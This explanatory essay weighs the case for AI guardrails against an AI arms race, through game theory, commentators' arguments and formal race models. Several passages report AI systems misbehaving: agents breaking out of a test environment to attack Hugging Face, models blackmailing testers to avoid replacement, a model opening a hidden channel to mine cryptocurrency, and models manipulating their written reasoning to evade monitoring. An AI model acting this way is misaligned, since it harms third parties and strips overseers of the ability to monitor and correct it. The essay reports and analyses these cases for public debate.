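# The case for AI guardrails and against an AI arms race between states and companies

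## What an AI race is and what guardrails are

An AI race is a competition in which each developer or state speeds up its work on artificial intelligence because it fears that a rival will get ahead. AI guardrails are limits meant to keep the development or use of AI safe. Engineers can build them into a system, companies can adopt them as policy, and governments can write them into law or treaties. The American writer and podcaster Sam Harris and other public commentators argue that companies and states in a race will neglect safety, and that rules should therefore be in place before a disaster. By the autumn of 2026, the heads of several frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, had called for a slower pace.

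### Three contests under one word

"AI race" can refer to at least three contests. Companies such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind and China's DeepSeek compete for customers, capital and researchers. States, above all the United States and China, compete for economic and strategic advantage. China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Militaries compete in weapons and targeting. The Pentagon's Project Maven, which began in 2017, uses machine learning to identify people and objects in drone footage, and several countries are working on weapons that can select and attack targets without a human decision. Only the military contest is an arms race in the traditional sense, though commentators call all three arms races.

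Commercial and national competition overlap because the same model can write advertising copy and find security flaws in a foreign power grid. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, treat the two as separate but overlapping perspectives. They credit commercial competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI's earlier statement *Built for broad benefit* described the incentives of both kinds of competition as hard to escape.

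It is still useful to distinguish the race between states from the race between companies, because a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. A national law can bind every company in a country at once, so that none of them loses ground to a domestic competitor by obeying it. No government can bind both the United States and China in the same way. A treaty against autonomous weapons would not affect the chatbot business. And when a company cites China to oppose a domestic safety rule, it is using the race between states to argue about the race between companies, in which its closest rival may be in the same city.

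### What the models can do, and why self-improvement changed the debate

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark measure progress by how long a person would need for the software tasks that a model can finish on its own. The model has to succeed only half the time, which is far from reliable. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes. A year later a newer Claude managed tasks of an hour and a half, and a year after that the figure was twelve hours. By September 2026 OpenAI was releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model that it rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own rules. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that current models can operate computers, work with people and with each other, and carry out research projects, and that they are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems.

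AI systems also do a growing share of the work of building their successors. If this goes far enough, it becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then build better ones still. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in mid-August, AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) at OpenAI put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour.

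Neither number measures how much faster research goes. Anthropic concedes that counting lines of code overstates the gain, and an agent's workday measures effort rather than results. A test of judgement in the same essay is a better guide. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour, and prompted various models to propose a different next step. A separate model that could see how each session ended rated the best model's suggestion above the human's choice 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the human had chosen well, it did so only about 20% of the time. In the spring of 2026, then, people were still better at deciding what to try next. OpenAI was aiming to have an automated researcher that could set its own questions by March 2028.

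Even partial automation of AI development changes the argument about racing. If this year's models help to build next year's, a lead of a few months may widen when it would once have closed, and every competitor has more to fear from slowing down. Meanwhile, the people who test and secure the models get less time with each one. But automation can speed up safety research too. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured progress against the gap between what the weak supervisor achieved alone and what the strong model achieved when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week or so, and the agents closed 97%. However, the method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Humans had also picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the hard part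 of safety work may well have no such rules.

Two dangers come up throughout the debate. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm, for instance to attack computer networks or engineer a pathogen. Loss of control is when an AI system pursues something that neither its makers nor its users intended, and they cannot stop or correct it. Alignment researchers try to prevent loss of control by getting systems to pursue what their makers and users intend.

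In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and, without being told to, launched a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), acknowledges that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This forecast is one person's estimate. Pachocki expects the line between misuse and misalignment to blur, because an agent trained and instructed to do harm is likely to go beyond what its operator wanted. This matters for the choice of guardrail, because checks on who may use a model do little to prevent harm that the model itself initiates.

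### Two games and a dilemma

Game theorists have two models for rivals who must each choose between restraint and racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both showed restraint than if both raced. In a stag hunt, restraint is each side's best choice if it trusts the other to show restraint too. The name comes from two hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The numbers below rank the four outcomes for one side, with higher numbers better. The rival has the same ranking from its own position.

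| This side | The rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Restraint | 3 | 4 |
| Racing | Restraint | 4 | 3 |
| Racing | Racing | 2 | 2 |
| Restraint | Racing | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only in their top two rows. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing scores higher than restraint whether the rival holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 1), so both sides race and each ends up with 2 when it could have had 3. That outcome is the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. The stag hunt has two equilibria, one where both sides hold back and one where both race, and trust determines which one they reach. If one side thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above one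 half. If being left behind is a disaster worth −3 instead of 1, *p* must be above five sixths.

The two games therefore need different remedies. In a stag hunt, it can be enough to let each side see what the other is doing. This is the purpose of verification, which means checking that a company or state is keeping to an agreed limit. In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs have to change, because a side that knows its rival is holding back still gains by racing ahead. With the numbers above, any penalty on racing worth more than one point makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does.

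Anthropic's essay contains evidence that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma and evidence that they are in a stag hunt. Anthropic writes that the incentive to "defect quietly" from a joint pause is enormous because whoever carries on could inherit the lead, which describes a prisoner's dilemma. But it also expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so, which is how a player in a stag hunt would reason. This is weak evidence of a stag hunt, since a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have every reason to make the same promise if it gains when others stop. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes OpenAI's account of pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". That account doesn't settle the question either, because restraining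 itself alone is a developer's worst outcome in both games.

How people rank the possible outcomes of a race depends a good deal on how dangerous they think the technology is. Those who believe the winner will hold a lasting and growing lead rank racing against a restrained rival as the best outcome. It ranks lower for people who think a reckless winner would probably lose control of its own system and suffer along with everybody else. Much of the disagreement over whether restraint is realistic therefore comes from disagreement about risk.

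States also face the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look like threats to another, which then responds in kind. AI is especially prone to this. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences against other AI. But a model that finds software weaknesses so that engineers can patch them finds the same weaknesses an attacker would want, and a foreign government cannot easily tell which use its owner intends. Two states that would both prefer mutual restraint can therefore lose the confidence in each other that the stag hunt requires, even if neither plans an attack.

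### Where guardrails can sit

There are four main levels.

- Inside the model: training that makes a system refuse harmful requests and keep to its users' intentions, together with monitoring of what it does.
- In company policy: a safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on the tests and safeguards that apply at each level of capability, and outside assessors with access to check it.
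- In national law: duties to test, report and submit to audit, with penalties for developers that fail to.
- Between states: shared standards or limits, and some means of verifying them.

Pachocki acknowledges that the innermost level does not work perfectly, which makes the others more necessary. One common training method rewards a model for following a written set of principles. This works well on average but depends on the model applying what it learned to situations that training never covered. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents kept to a boundary against manipulating people but ignored the spirit of others. A second method trains a model on material that encourages good conduct, but intensive training toward difficult goals can gradually erode the effect as the model learns to bend its reasoning to suit the goal.

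OpenAI has checked for both mainly by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this less and less, partly because newer models are much smarter even without writing out their reasoning, and partly because they are getting better at manipulating what they write. He wants developers' voluntary frameworks to become mandatory safety standards for further development, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

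Racing puts a different pressure on each level of guardrails. Safety training and testing take time and compute (the processing power used to train and run models) that a developer could use to make its models more capable. A company can rewrite its own policy when a competitor pulls ahead. A law removes that option for every developer in the country, but only an agreement between states can remove it for developers abroad.

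### From a pause to pacing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the best-known early call for restraint, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Other AI research could continue and existing products could stay on the market, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). More than 30,000 people signed, according to Aguirre (2024) in *The Pause Letter*. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

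No laboratory paused. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected any to. He said executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom", a competition that wears down safety standards.

Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. He argues that the extra months would have been of little use because the models were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world, and studying their alignment was like studying human psychology in bacteria. He has a point about laboratory research, but his argument is less persuasive about institutions, and the letter also criticized a lack of planning and management. Work on verification could have begun in 2023 without a capable model to study. Anthropic itself observes that earlier systems for verifying arms limits took decades to build, and that there is not that much time now.

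The calls of 2026 came from inside the industry and were mostly for pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, because each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

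Pachocki went further on 6 September, writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Amodei also called for pacing within a week. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Musk, who also runs an AI company, posted "Dario is right", and that Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering a slowdown.

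Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far it may surpass people, with the limits loosening as safety methods improved. Constantin noted that the proposal left out where the first limit should be set, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

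### Which evidence bears on which claim

The case for guardrails is a chain of claims that need different kinds of evidence. The first claim is that racing makes people neglect safety. Formal models can show what follows from a given set of payoffs, but somebody has to choose the payoffs, as in the table above. Experiments record what people or AI models do in such games, usually for small stakes. Companies and governments face real stakes, but their motives are harder to establish from the record, since a developer that shortens a safety test seldom says that a competitor was the reason.

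Proof that racing is harmful would not show that guardrails would help. Useful evidence on guardrails comes from how existing laws and company policies have worked, and from how past arms agreements fared when a party had reason to cheat. Those agreements and the current conduct of the US and Chinese governments also bear on the objection that rivals will never stop. Studies of what regulation costs, and which firms end up paying, can test the developers' complaint that rules slow useful work and favour the largest companies. Surveys of the public are good evidence of what voters would accept, but not of how likely a catastrophe is. Surveys of AI researchers are slightly better evidence of the danger, though the researchers are forecasting something that has never happened.

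## The argument as Sam Harris and other commentators make it

Sam Harris, who has a doctorate in neuroscience and hosts the podcast *Making Sense*, made the case to a large audience in a 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* He offered three assumptions about intelligence and challenged anyone who doubted that superintelligent AI was possible to say which one was wrong. These are the first three premises below. The other four come from elsewhere in the talk.

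1. Intelligence is information processing in physical systems. Brains consist of atoms and manage general intelligence, so machines could manage it too.
2. People will keep improving their machines, because intelligence is "our most valuable resource".
3. Human beings do not stand at the peak of intelligence, or anywhere near it.
4. Once machines are far more competent than people, "the slightest divergence between their goals and our own could destroy us".
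5. Nobody knows how long it will take to create the conditions for building such machines safely.
6. To win the race is to win the world, so companies and governments will probably see themselves as racing against everyone else.
7. Racers do whatever is easier first, and building superintelligence is easier than building it safely.

If all seven hold, someone will probably build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. The seventh follows Harris's own argument least closely. The harder task he had in mind was completing the neuroscience needed to merge AI with human brains, which some people had proposed as a route to safety, but the general version extends his point only slightly. In 2016 he had no solution, but he wanted something like a Manhattan Project to work out how to avoid an arms race and align the technology with human interests.

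### Machines smarter than people

Harris defended the second premise by asking what could permanently stop people from improving their machines. He could think only of nuclear war, a pandemic or something else bad enough to wreck civilization, and concluded that "there's no brake to pull". A rule that slowed development for a few years while safety work caught up would be a kind of brake, but it is compatible with everything in the talk, because Harris ruled out only a stop that lasts "generation after generation".

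He also claimed that the rate of progress doesn't matter, because any progress will eventually get there. This isn't strictly true, since improvements can continue forever and still approach a ceiling, just as the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never passes 1. Intelligence far above the human level may be possible but out of reach of present methods. Progress since 2016 shows little sign of such a ceiling, though, and the software tasks that models can finish were still getting longer in 2026.

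Harris illustrates the fourth premise with ants. People don't hate ants and often step over them, but they destroy a colony without concern when it is in the way of a new building. Harris fears that machines could treat people with the same indifference, and he thinks malice is unlikely. The comparison is imperfect because developers try to make AI systems care about people, whereas nobody designed people to care about ants. It is a good illustration of how badly things could go if alignment failed, but it isn't evidence of how likely that failure is.

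In 2016 people were usually reassured that superintelligent AI was 50 or 100 years away. Harris called that a non sequitur, since making it safe might take just as long. Few people close to the technology still give such distant dates. Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute who had just joined OpenAI's board, gave a much earlier one in a November 2026 interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He estimated a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year.

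### Why a fast mind makes rivals race

In his best-known calculation, Harris imagined an AI no cleverer than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT but a million times faster, because electronic circuits, he said, work about a million times faster than biochemical ones. In one week it would do a million weeks of work, or about 19,200 years, which he rounded to 20,000. At that speed, a developer six months ahead of its rivals would be 500,000 years of work ahead.

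The arithmetic is fine, but the starting figure is doubtful. A model performs an enormous number of operations for every word it produces, so the switching speed of its circuits is a poor measure of how fast it thinks. Today's models write much faster than people, though nowhere near a million times faster. Developers can make up some of the difference by running many copies at once.

A second difficulty is that research involves more than thinking. Suppose a share *w* of a project's time goes on work that nobody can speed up, such as growing cells or building a factory. Making the thinking *s* times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of 1/(*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*), which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If *s* is a million and *w* is one tenth, the project goes only ten times faster, and a six-month lead is worth five years of work at the normal pace. If *w* is one hundredth,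 the lead is worth fifty years. In mathematics and hacking *w* may be very small, so a lead could matter most in cyberwarfare.

Harris's argument would hold even if the lead were far smaller than his 500,000 years. A rival that expects to fall even five years behind in weapons has reason to race, and it will act on its beliefs about the lead, whether or not they are correct. Harris thought that mere rumours of a breakthrough could make people "go berserk". The Future of Life Institute wrote in its summary of the talk that governments might then have strong incentives to build superintelligence first or to attack whoever was about to build it.

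This part of the argument also assumes that the leader can keep its lead. Christiano warns that China could steal a superintelligence during its development, and that the American laboratories would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. He wants them to pause further work on algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets. If he is right, keeping a lead depends on security, and a developer that neglects security to go faster may end up helping its rival.

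### Winning the race or leaving it

Harris later took a position that seems to conflict with this argument. In *Is AI aligned with our human interests?*, an interview that the online publisher Big Think released as a podcast on 9 May 2025, he said that the United States was in an arms race with China and could not opt out, and that opting out would be bad even if it were possible. "I think we need to win the arms race," Harris said, because nobody should want to find out what a hostile totalitarian society would do with "God-like power". He added that winning would leave most of the problems with AI unsolved.

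He had also changed his mind about autonomous weapons, which he used to regard as bad almost by definition. He now thought that they might one day judge when to use lethal force better than a person does, and that America would need them anyway because China was certain to try to build them. Yet in the same interview he called global cooperation the real solution and said that countries ultimately have to reach a point where "we don't fear the Chinese and they don't fear us".

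This is consistent if "opt out" means stopping alone. Racing is the best reply to a racing rival in both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, so a person can favour racing today and an agreement as soon as one is available. Harris did not say whether America should still race if China verifiably held back. His hope for a world without mutual fear suggests that he would want America to hold back too, but he might not, since he also insisted that "we should get powerful AI before those people".

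A harder problem for him is that winning helps only if the winner can control what it has built. Suppose, for illustration, that a controlled victory for one's own side is worth 1, a rival's controlled victory is worth *v*, and loss of control is worth 0. Suppose also that racing raises the chance of winning from 40% to 80% but cuts the chance that the winner keeps control from 90% to 50%. Racing is then worth 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.2*v*) and restraint 0.9 × (0.4 + 0.6*v*), so racing is better only if *v* is below about 0.09, meaning that a controlled Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as losing control. But if racing cuts the chance of control only from 90% to 85%, racing is better for any *v* up to about 0.86.

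Harris clearly puts *v* very low. He didn't say how much he thinks racing reduces control, so his advice to win the race is hard to assess. If his own seventh premise is right, the reduction could be large. Racing harder also worsens the security dilemma, which makes the cooperation he hopes for less likely.

### Tristan Harris on incentives and catastrophe

In April 2026 Sam Harris released *Escaping an Anti-Human Future* (2026), a conversation with Tristan Harris, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology and is best known for criticizing social media. In the transcript from The Singju Post (2026), Sam Harris again presents the case for racing. If superintelligence arrives in a single step, he says, being two months ahead might be enough to win the world. He then undercuts this argument with a point he credits to his guest. America was first with social media, so "what exactly did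 we win?"

Tristan Harris starts from incentives, quoting the investor Charlie Munger: "If you show me the incentives, I'll show you the outcome." Social media companies competed for attention, and he says this produced all the effects he and his colleagues had predicted, such as shorter attention spans and more extreme content. He applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that neither subscriptions nor advertising could repay what investors have put in, so the companies must be aiming to replace human labour.

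Incentives predict a good deal, but only if one counts all of them. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying is very safe, partly because a crash can ruin an airline and a regulator can ground its fleet. Tristan Harris is also judging the accuracy of his own forecasts, and he blames the arms race for too much. He blames it for copyright infringement, teenage suicides linked to chatbots and mass unemployment, but a company with no competitors would still profit from replacing workers. To show that racing does harm, one has to compare what companies do in a race with what the same companies would have done without rivals.

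His asymmetry argument is stronger. "The upsides don't prevent the downsides," he says, while the downsides can destroy the world in which anyone would enjoy the upsides. A new cancer drug is no help against an engineered pathogen that wipes out humanity, and growth of 15% a year means little if a cyberweapon has taken down the financial system. Simply subtracting the harms from the benefits is therefore a mistake. If *B* is the total benefit of advanced AI and *p* the chance of a catastrophe that destroys it, the expected benefit is (1 − *p*)*B*, and a catastrophe destroys more when *B* is larger.

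Even so, some upsides do prevent downsides. Better vaccines would blunt a pathogen, and Tristan Harris himself wants AI to find and repair software flaws before attackers use them. The asymmetry also doesn't determine how much delay is worth accepting. If the risk is *p*, a delay that loses a share *d* of the benefit and lowers the risk by *r* is worthwhile when (1 − *p* + *r*)(1 − *d*) is greater than 1 − *p*. With a 10% risk, a delay that loses 1% of the benefit has to lower the risk by about 0.9 percentage points. People who are dying of cancer now would lose far more than 1% of the benefit, which is the accelerationists' best reply.

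The two men differ most over timing. Tristan Harris thinks either an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl will force governments to act, or people will see where AI is heading and create guardrails first. His model for the second is the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which frightened Ronald Reagan about nuclear war. He doubts that anyone could still steer AI's development after a disaster. Sam Harris finds it hard to imagine what besides a disaster would get America and China to negotiate, and says that a Chernobyl-scale event "might be the best-case scenario at this point".

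Sam Harris's political prediction may be too gloomy. The attack on Hugging Face was far less serious than Chernobyl, yet Amodei cited it when he called for pacing. Even if Harris is right, waiting for a disaster is a poor policy. People can learn from a disaster only if they survive it and can still respond, and they might not be able to do either after the loss of control that worries Harris most.

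Sam Harris uses the Y2K bug to illustrate a political drawback of acting early. Programmers feared that computers would fail when the year 2000 began, and they repaired many systems beforehand. Almost nothing happened, even in countries that did much less, and many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary. If AI guardrails work, their supporters will have the same difficulty proving that they were needed.

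Part of Sam Harris's case applies even if humans keep control of AI. He told the TED audience that even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could produce a few trillionaires and mass unemployment, and he repeated the point in 2026. Tristan Harris adds the "intelligence curse", an idea from an essay by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. States that live on oil revenue have little reason to invest in their people, and the same might be true of states that lived on AI revenue. The remedies for these problems are mostly taxes and ways of sharing wealth, and slower development would help only by giving governments more time to arrange them.

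### Yudkowsky and Soares: nobody should build it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has worked on alignment for more than two decades, want to halt the development of superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that an AI gets its goals from a training process rather than from code its engineers write. The process adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, but the resulting drives may lead it to pursue something else once it has more power. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because it provides energy, though people later invented sweeteners with no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it.

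They discussed the book with Harris on his podcast, using examples such as Microsoft's Bing chatbot and Anthropic's simulated tests, according to StationLM's *Making Sense with Sam Harris*. They think Harris's question of whether America or China will build superintelligence first doesn't matter, because nobody would win the race. They want governments to sign a treaty banning work toward superintelligence, put large clusters of AI chips under international supervision, and enforce the ban even against countries that refuse to sign.

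The treaty is meant for developers who don't believe these commentators. If every developer did, no treaty would be needed, because racing would be each one's worst move. Tristan Harris also worries about developers who believe the argument and would race anyway. He suspects that some company heads think the end of the world is inevitable and would rather it had their "logo on it". He is guessing at what they think, but if even one of them does think that way, persuasion alone won't be enough.

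The conclusion's weak point is its certainty. The sweetener example gives reason to expect trained goals to drift from intended ones, but a system with slightly wrong goals need not be lethal. In 2026 Harris made the related argument that there must be more ways to build an unaligned superintelligence than an aligned one, so nobody should expect to find an aligned one by chance. But engineers don't rely on chance. Most possible arrangements of an aircraft's parts wouldn't fly, yet engineers build aircraft that do by testing them and learning from crashes. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an escaped superintelligence would allow no second attempt, and Harris said much the same in 2016. The disagreement is therefore about whether failures in weaker systems can teach engineers enough about stronger ones.

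### Andreessen's objection

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who co-founded the browser company Netscape, thinks the fear rests on a mistake about what AI is. In June 2023 he published *Why AI Will Save the World*, a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words telling people to stop "freaking out", as Guzman (2023) reported in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*. He wrote that AI is a computer program like any other, and that people own and control it. Three weeks later he debated Harris on Harris's podcast, in *Debating the Future of AI* (2023).

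According to Summify's *Debating the Future of AI*, Harris and Andreessen both thought intelligence was a great good, and neither believed that everyone would agree to stop developing AI. They disagreed about whether AI could turn on people. Andreessen called the idea a category error, arguing that evolution gave animals a drive to survive but nothing gave software one, so it has no reason to be hostile. Harris answered that a competent system can form goals along the way that nobody foresaw, and can harm people without hostility, as a builder harms insects.

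Sam Harris has the stronger argument in this exchange. A chess program takes its opponent's queen without any desire to win. Staying switched on and gaining resources are useful steps toward almost any goal, so a system might take them without any instinct for survival. Tristan Harris describes two cases that came after the debate. In the first, testers gave models from several developers simulated company emails showing that the models were about to be replaced. By his figures, the models resorted to blackmail between 79% and 96% of the time. Officials objected that the testers had coaxed the models into it. In the second case, which was not a test, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba was training opened a hidden channel to the outside and began mining cryptocurrency. Both cases are hard to reconcile with the claim that software only does what its owners tell it to, though neither is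 evidence that a model wants to rule the world.

Andreessen also argued that people could unplug a hostile AI. Harris replied that hospitals and banks will come to depend on these systems, so shutting them down would be a disaster. Andreessen's argument is still partly right while the largest models need huge data centres that are easy to find. But maintaining the ability to shut them down and deciding in advance when to use it would be a guardrail, and someone has to do both.

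Andreessen was also optimistic because language models can reason well about ethics, which he attributed to their having learned from the whole of human writing. But a system can explain right and wrong well without doing what is right.

The dispute continues despite the incidents and the arguments. In June 2026 Andreessen still held, in Malice and Andreessen (2026), *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity*, that common fears about technology rest on a misunderstanding of how innovation creates opportunity. In October the AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan maintained, in an interview by Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, that the doomers are wrong. Sam Harris admits that he cannot understand how informed people can be so unworried, and Tristan Harris suggests that some are lying or have a financial interest in optimism. That may be true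 of some of them, but it does not show that their arguments are wrong, and campaigners who raise money to warn about AI have interests of their own.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more careful objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world as much as electricity did, but over decades. After a method is invented, companies have to build products with it and organizations have to change how they work, which is slowest where a mistake can kill someone. They also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that people decide what a system can access, however capable it is, and can keep control through monitoring, restricted permissions and fail-safes even if alignment stays imperfect.

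Tristan Harris replied to the phrase "normal technology" while answering David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who had suggested in 2025 that progress was levelling off. Harris pointed to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. This is a good answer to Sacks, but it does little to weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because they can accept that capabilities are growing fast and still expect adoption to be slow.

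The speed of adoption inside the AI companies is a stronger objection to the view that AI will spread slowly. Claude came to write most of Anthropic's new code within about fifteen months, with no equivalent of a hospital board or safety regulator to slow adoption. If AI speeds up AI research, this one industry may matter more than all the industries that adopt AI slowly. Attackers don't wait for institutions to adapt either. The Hugging Face attack is evidence for both sides of the debate about control, because the restrictions on OpenAI's agents failed but the damage was small enough to repair.

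Narayanan and Kapoor support guardrails such as monitoring and fail-safes. They also favour resilience, meaning defences that limit damage wherever it comes from. They oppose keeping powerful models in a few hands, partly because that concentrates power, and they object to a halt or a licensing system that assumes superintelligence is close.

### From danger to guardrails

Someone who accepts all seven of Harris's premises has reason to think the race dangerous. To conclude that governments and companies should now agree on limits, the same person needs four more:

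8. Competition makes developers and states less careful than they would otherwise be.
9. Enough rivals would hold back if others did.
10. Someone can check whether they are holding back.
11. The costs are bearable, including lost or delayed benefits and the power that regulators gain.

For the eighth, Tristan Harris cites a figure, already two years old at the time, that 2,000 times as much money goes into making AI more powerful as into making it safe. That may show neglect, but it doesn't show that competition caused it, since a monopolist might spend just as little on safety. On the ninth, he appeals to self-interest, arguing that America loses if China makes a fatal mistake and vice versa. This works only if both governments believe such a mistake is possible.

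He would make it a crime to let an AI system improve itself repeatedly with no human involved. The tenth premise gets difficult here, because an inspector would have to judge how much human involvement is enough and then find out whether it had taken place. He hopes to keep most of AI's benefits by speeding up narrow uses in medicine, education and energy while holding back general, autonomous systems. But companies increasingly use the same general models for the narrow work, so limiting those models may also limit the narrow uses.

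## What formal models of a race predict

Premises 8 and 9 are that competition makes rivals less careful, and that enough of them would hold back if others did. Since 2013, philosophers and economists have tried to derive both from assumptions about what the rivals want, what they know and how dangerous the technology is. In nearly all of their models, self-interested rivals can race into a disaster that none of them wants. But the models conflict on whether more competitors make this worse, whether rivals should know about each other's progress, and whether fear of the disaster slows anyone down.

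### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and a maximum *m*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

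If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *x* raises its chance of winning by *x*/*m*, and a win taken from a rival is worth *se* to it. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk *x* of disaster. The gain *xse*/*m* equals the loss *x*/*n* when *s* = *m*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *m*/(*en*), or zero if *m* is at least *en*. More teams or more enmity raise this chance. A larger *m* reduces it, because lowering safety then does less to make up for a lack of capability.

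The table shows the chance of disaster when *m* is 1.5, which means that teams' capabilities can differ by up to 1.5 times what a team gains by dropping all its precautions.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

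The risk in every row is higher when teams know their capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to be less cautious. The case for secrecy here depends on the model's assumption that all teams choose only once, at the same time. None can offer to slow down if another does, so they can use the information only to judge how much danger they must accept to win. Rivals who watch each other over months or years can use the same information to cooperate.

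Adding teams doesn't always increase the risk. If *m* is 10, *e* is 1 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. This is because only weak teams gamble here, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

### Does it matter how many companies race?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, spreading the same total resources over more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

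They also found a critical number of firms, above which firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Suppose, for illustration, that a safe AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, a disaster is worth −20 to everyone, and a rival working alone has a 50% chance of causing one. A firm that stays out has an expected result of −10. If joining gives it a 50% chance of winning but raises the risk of disaster to 55%, its expected result is 0.45 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.55 × 20 = −8.75. It does better by joining, although AGI at that level of risk is worth −6.5 even to a firm that is certain to win. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

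This helps explain why company heads might warn about AI while spending billions on it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such firms may want industry-wide rules for selfish reasons, because common limits ease the pressure to keep up with rivals. The 2026 calls for pacing fit this account, but they would also fit if the alarm were sincere.

In the model, extra resources always bring AGI closer, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, more computing power can leave room for safety work, so a limit on compute could increase the risk. A public project that put safety first could lead private firms to be more careful, and so could one firm's credible promise to slow down. Merging firms would also reduce the risk, but the model covers only speed and catastrophe, not what a monopolist might do with an AGI it controls.

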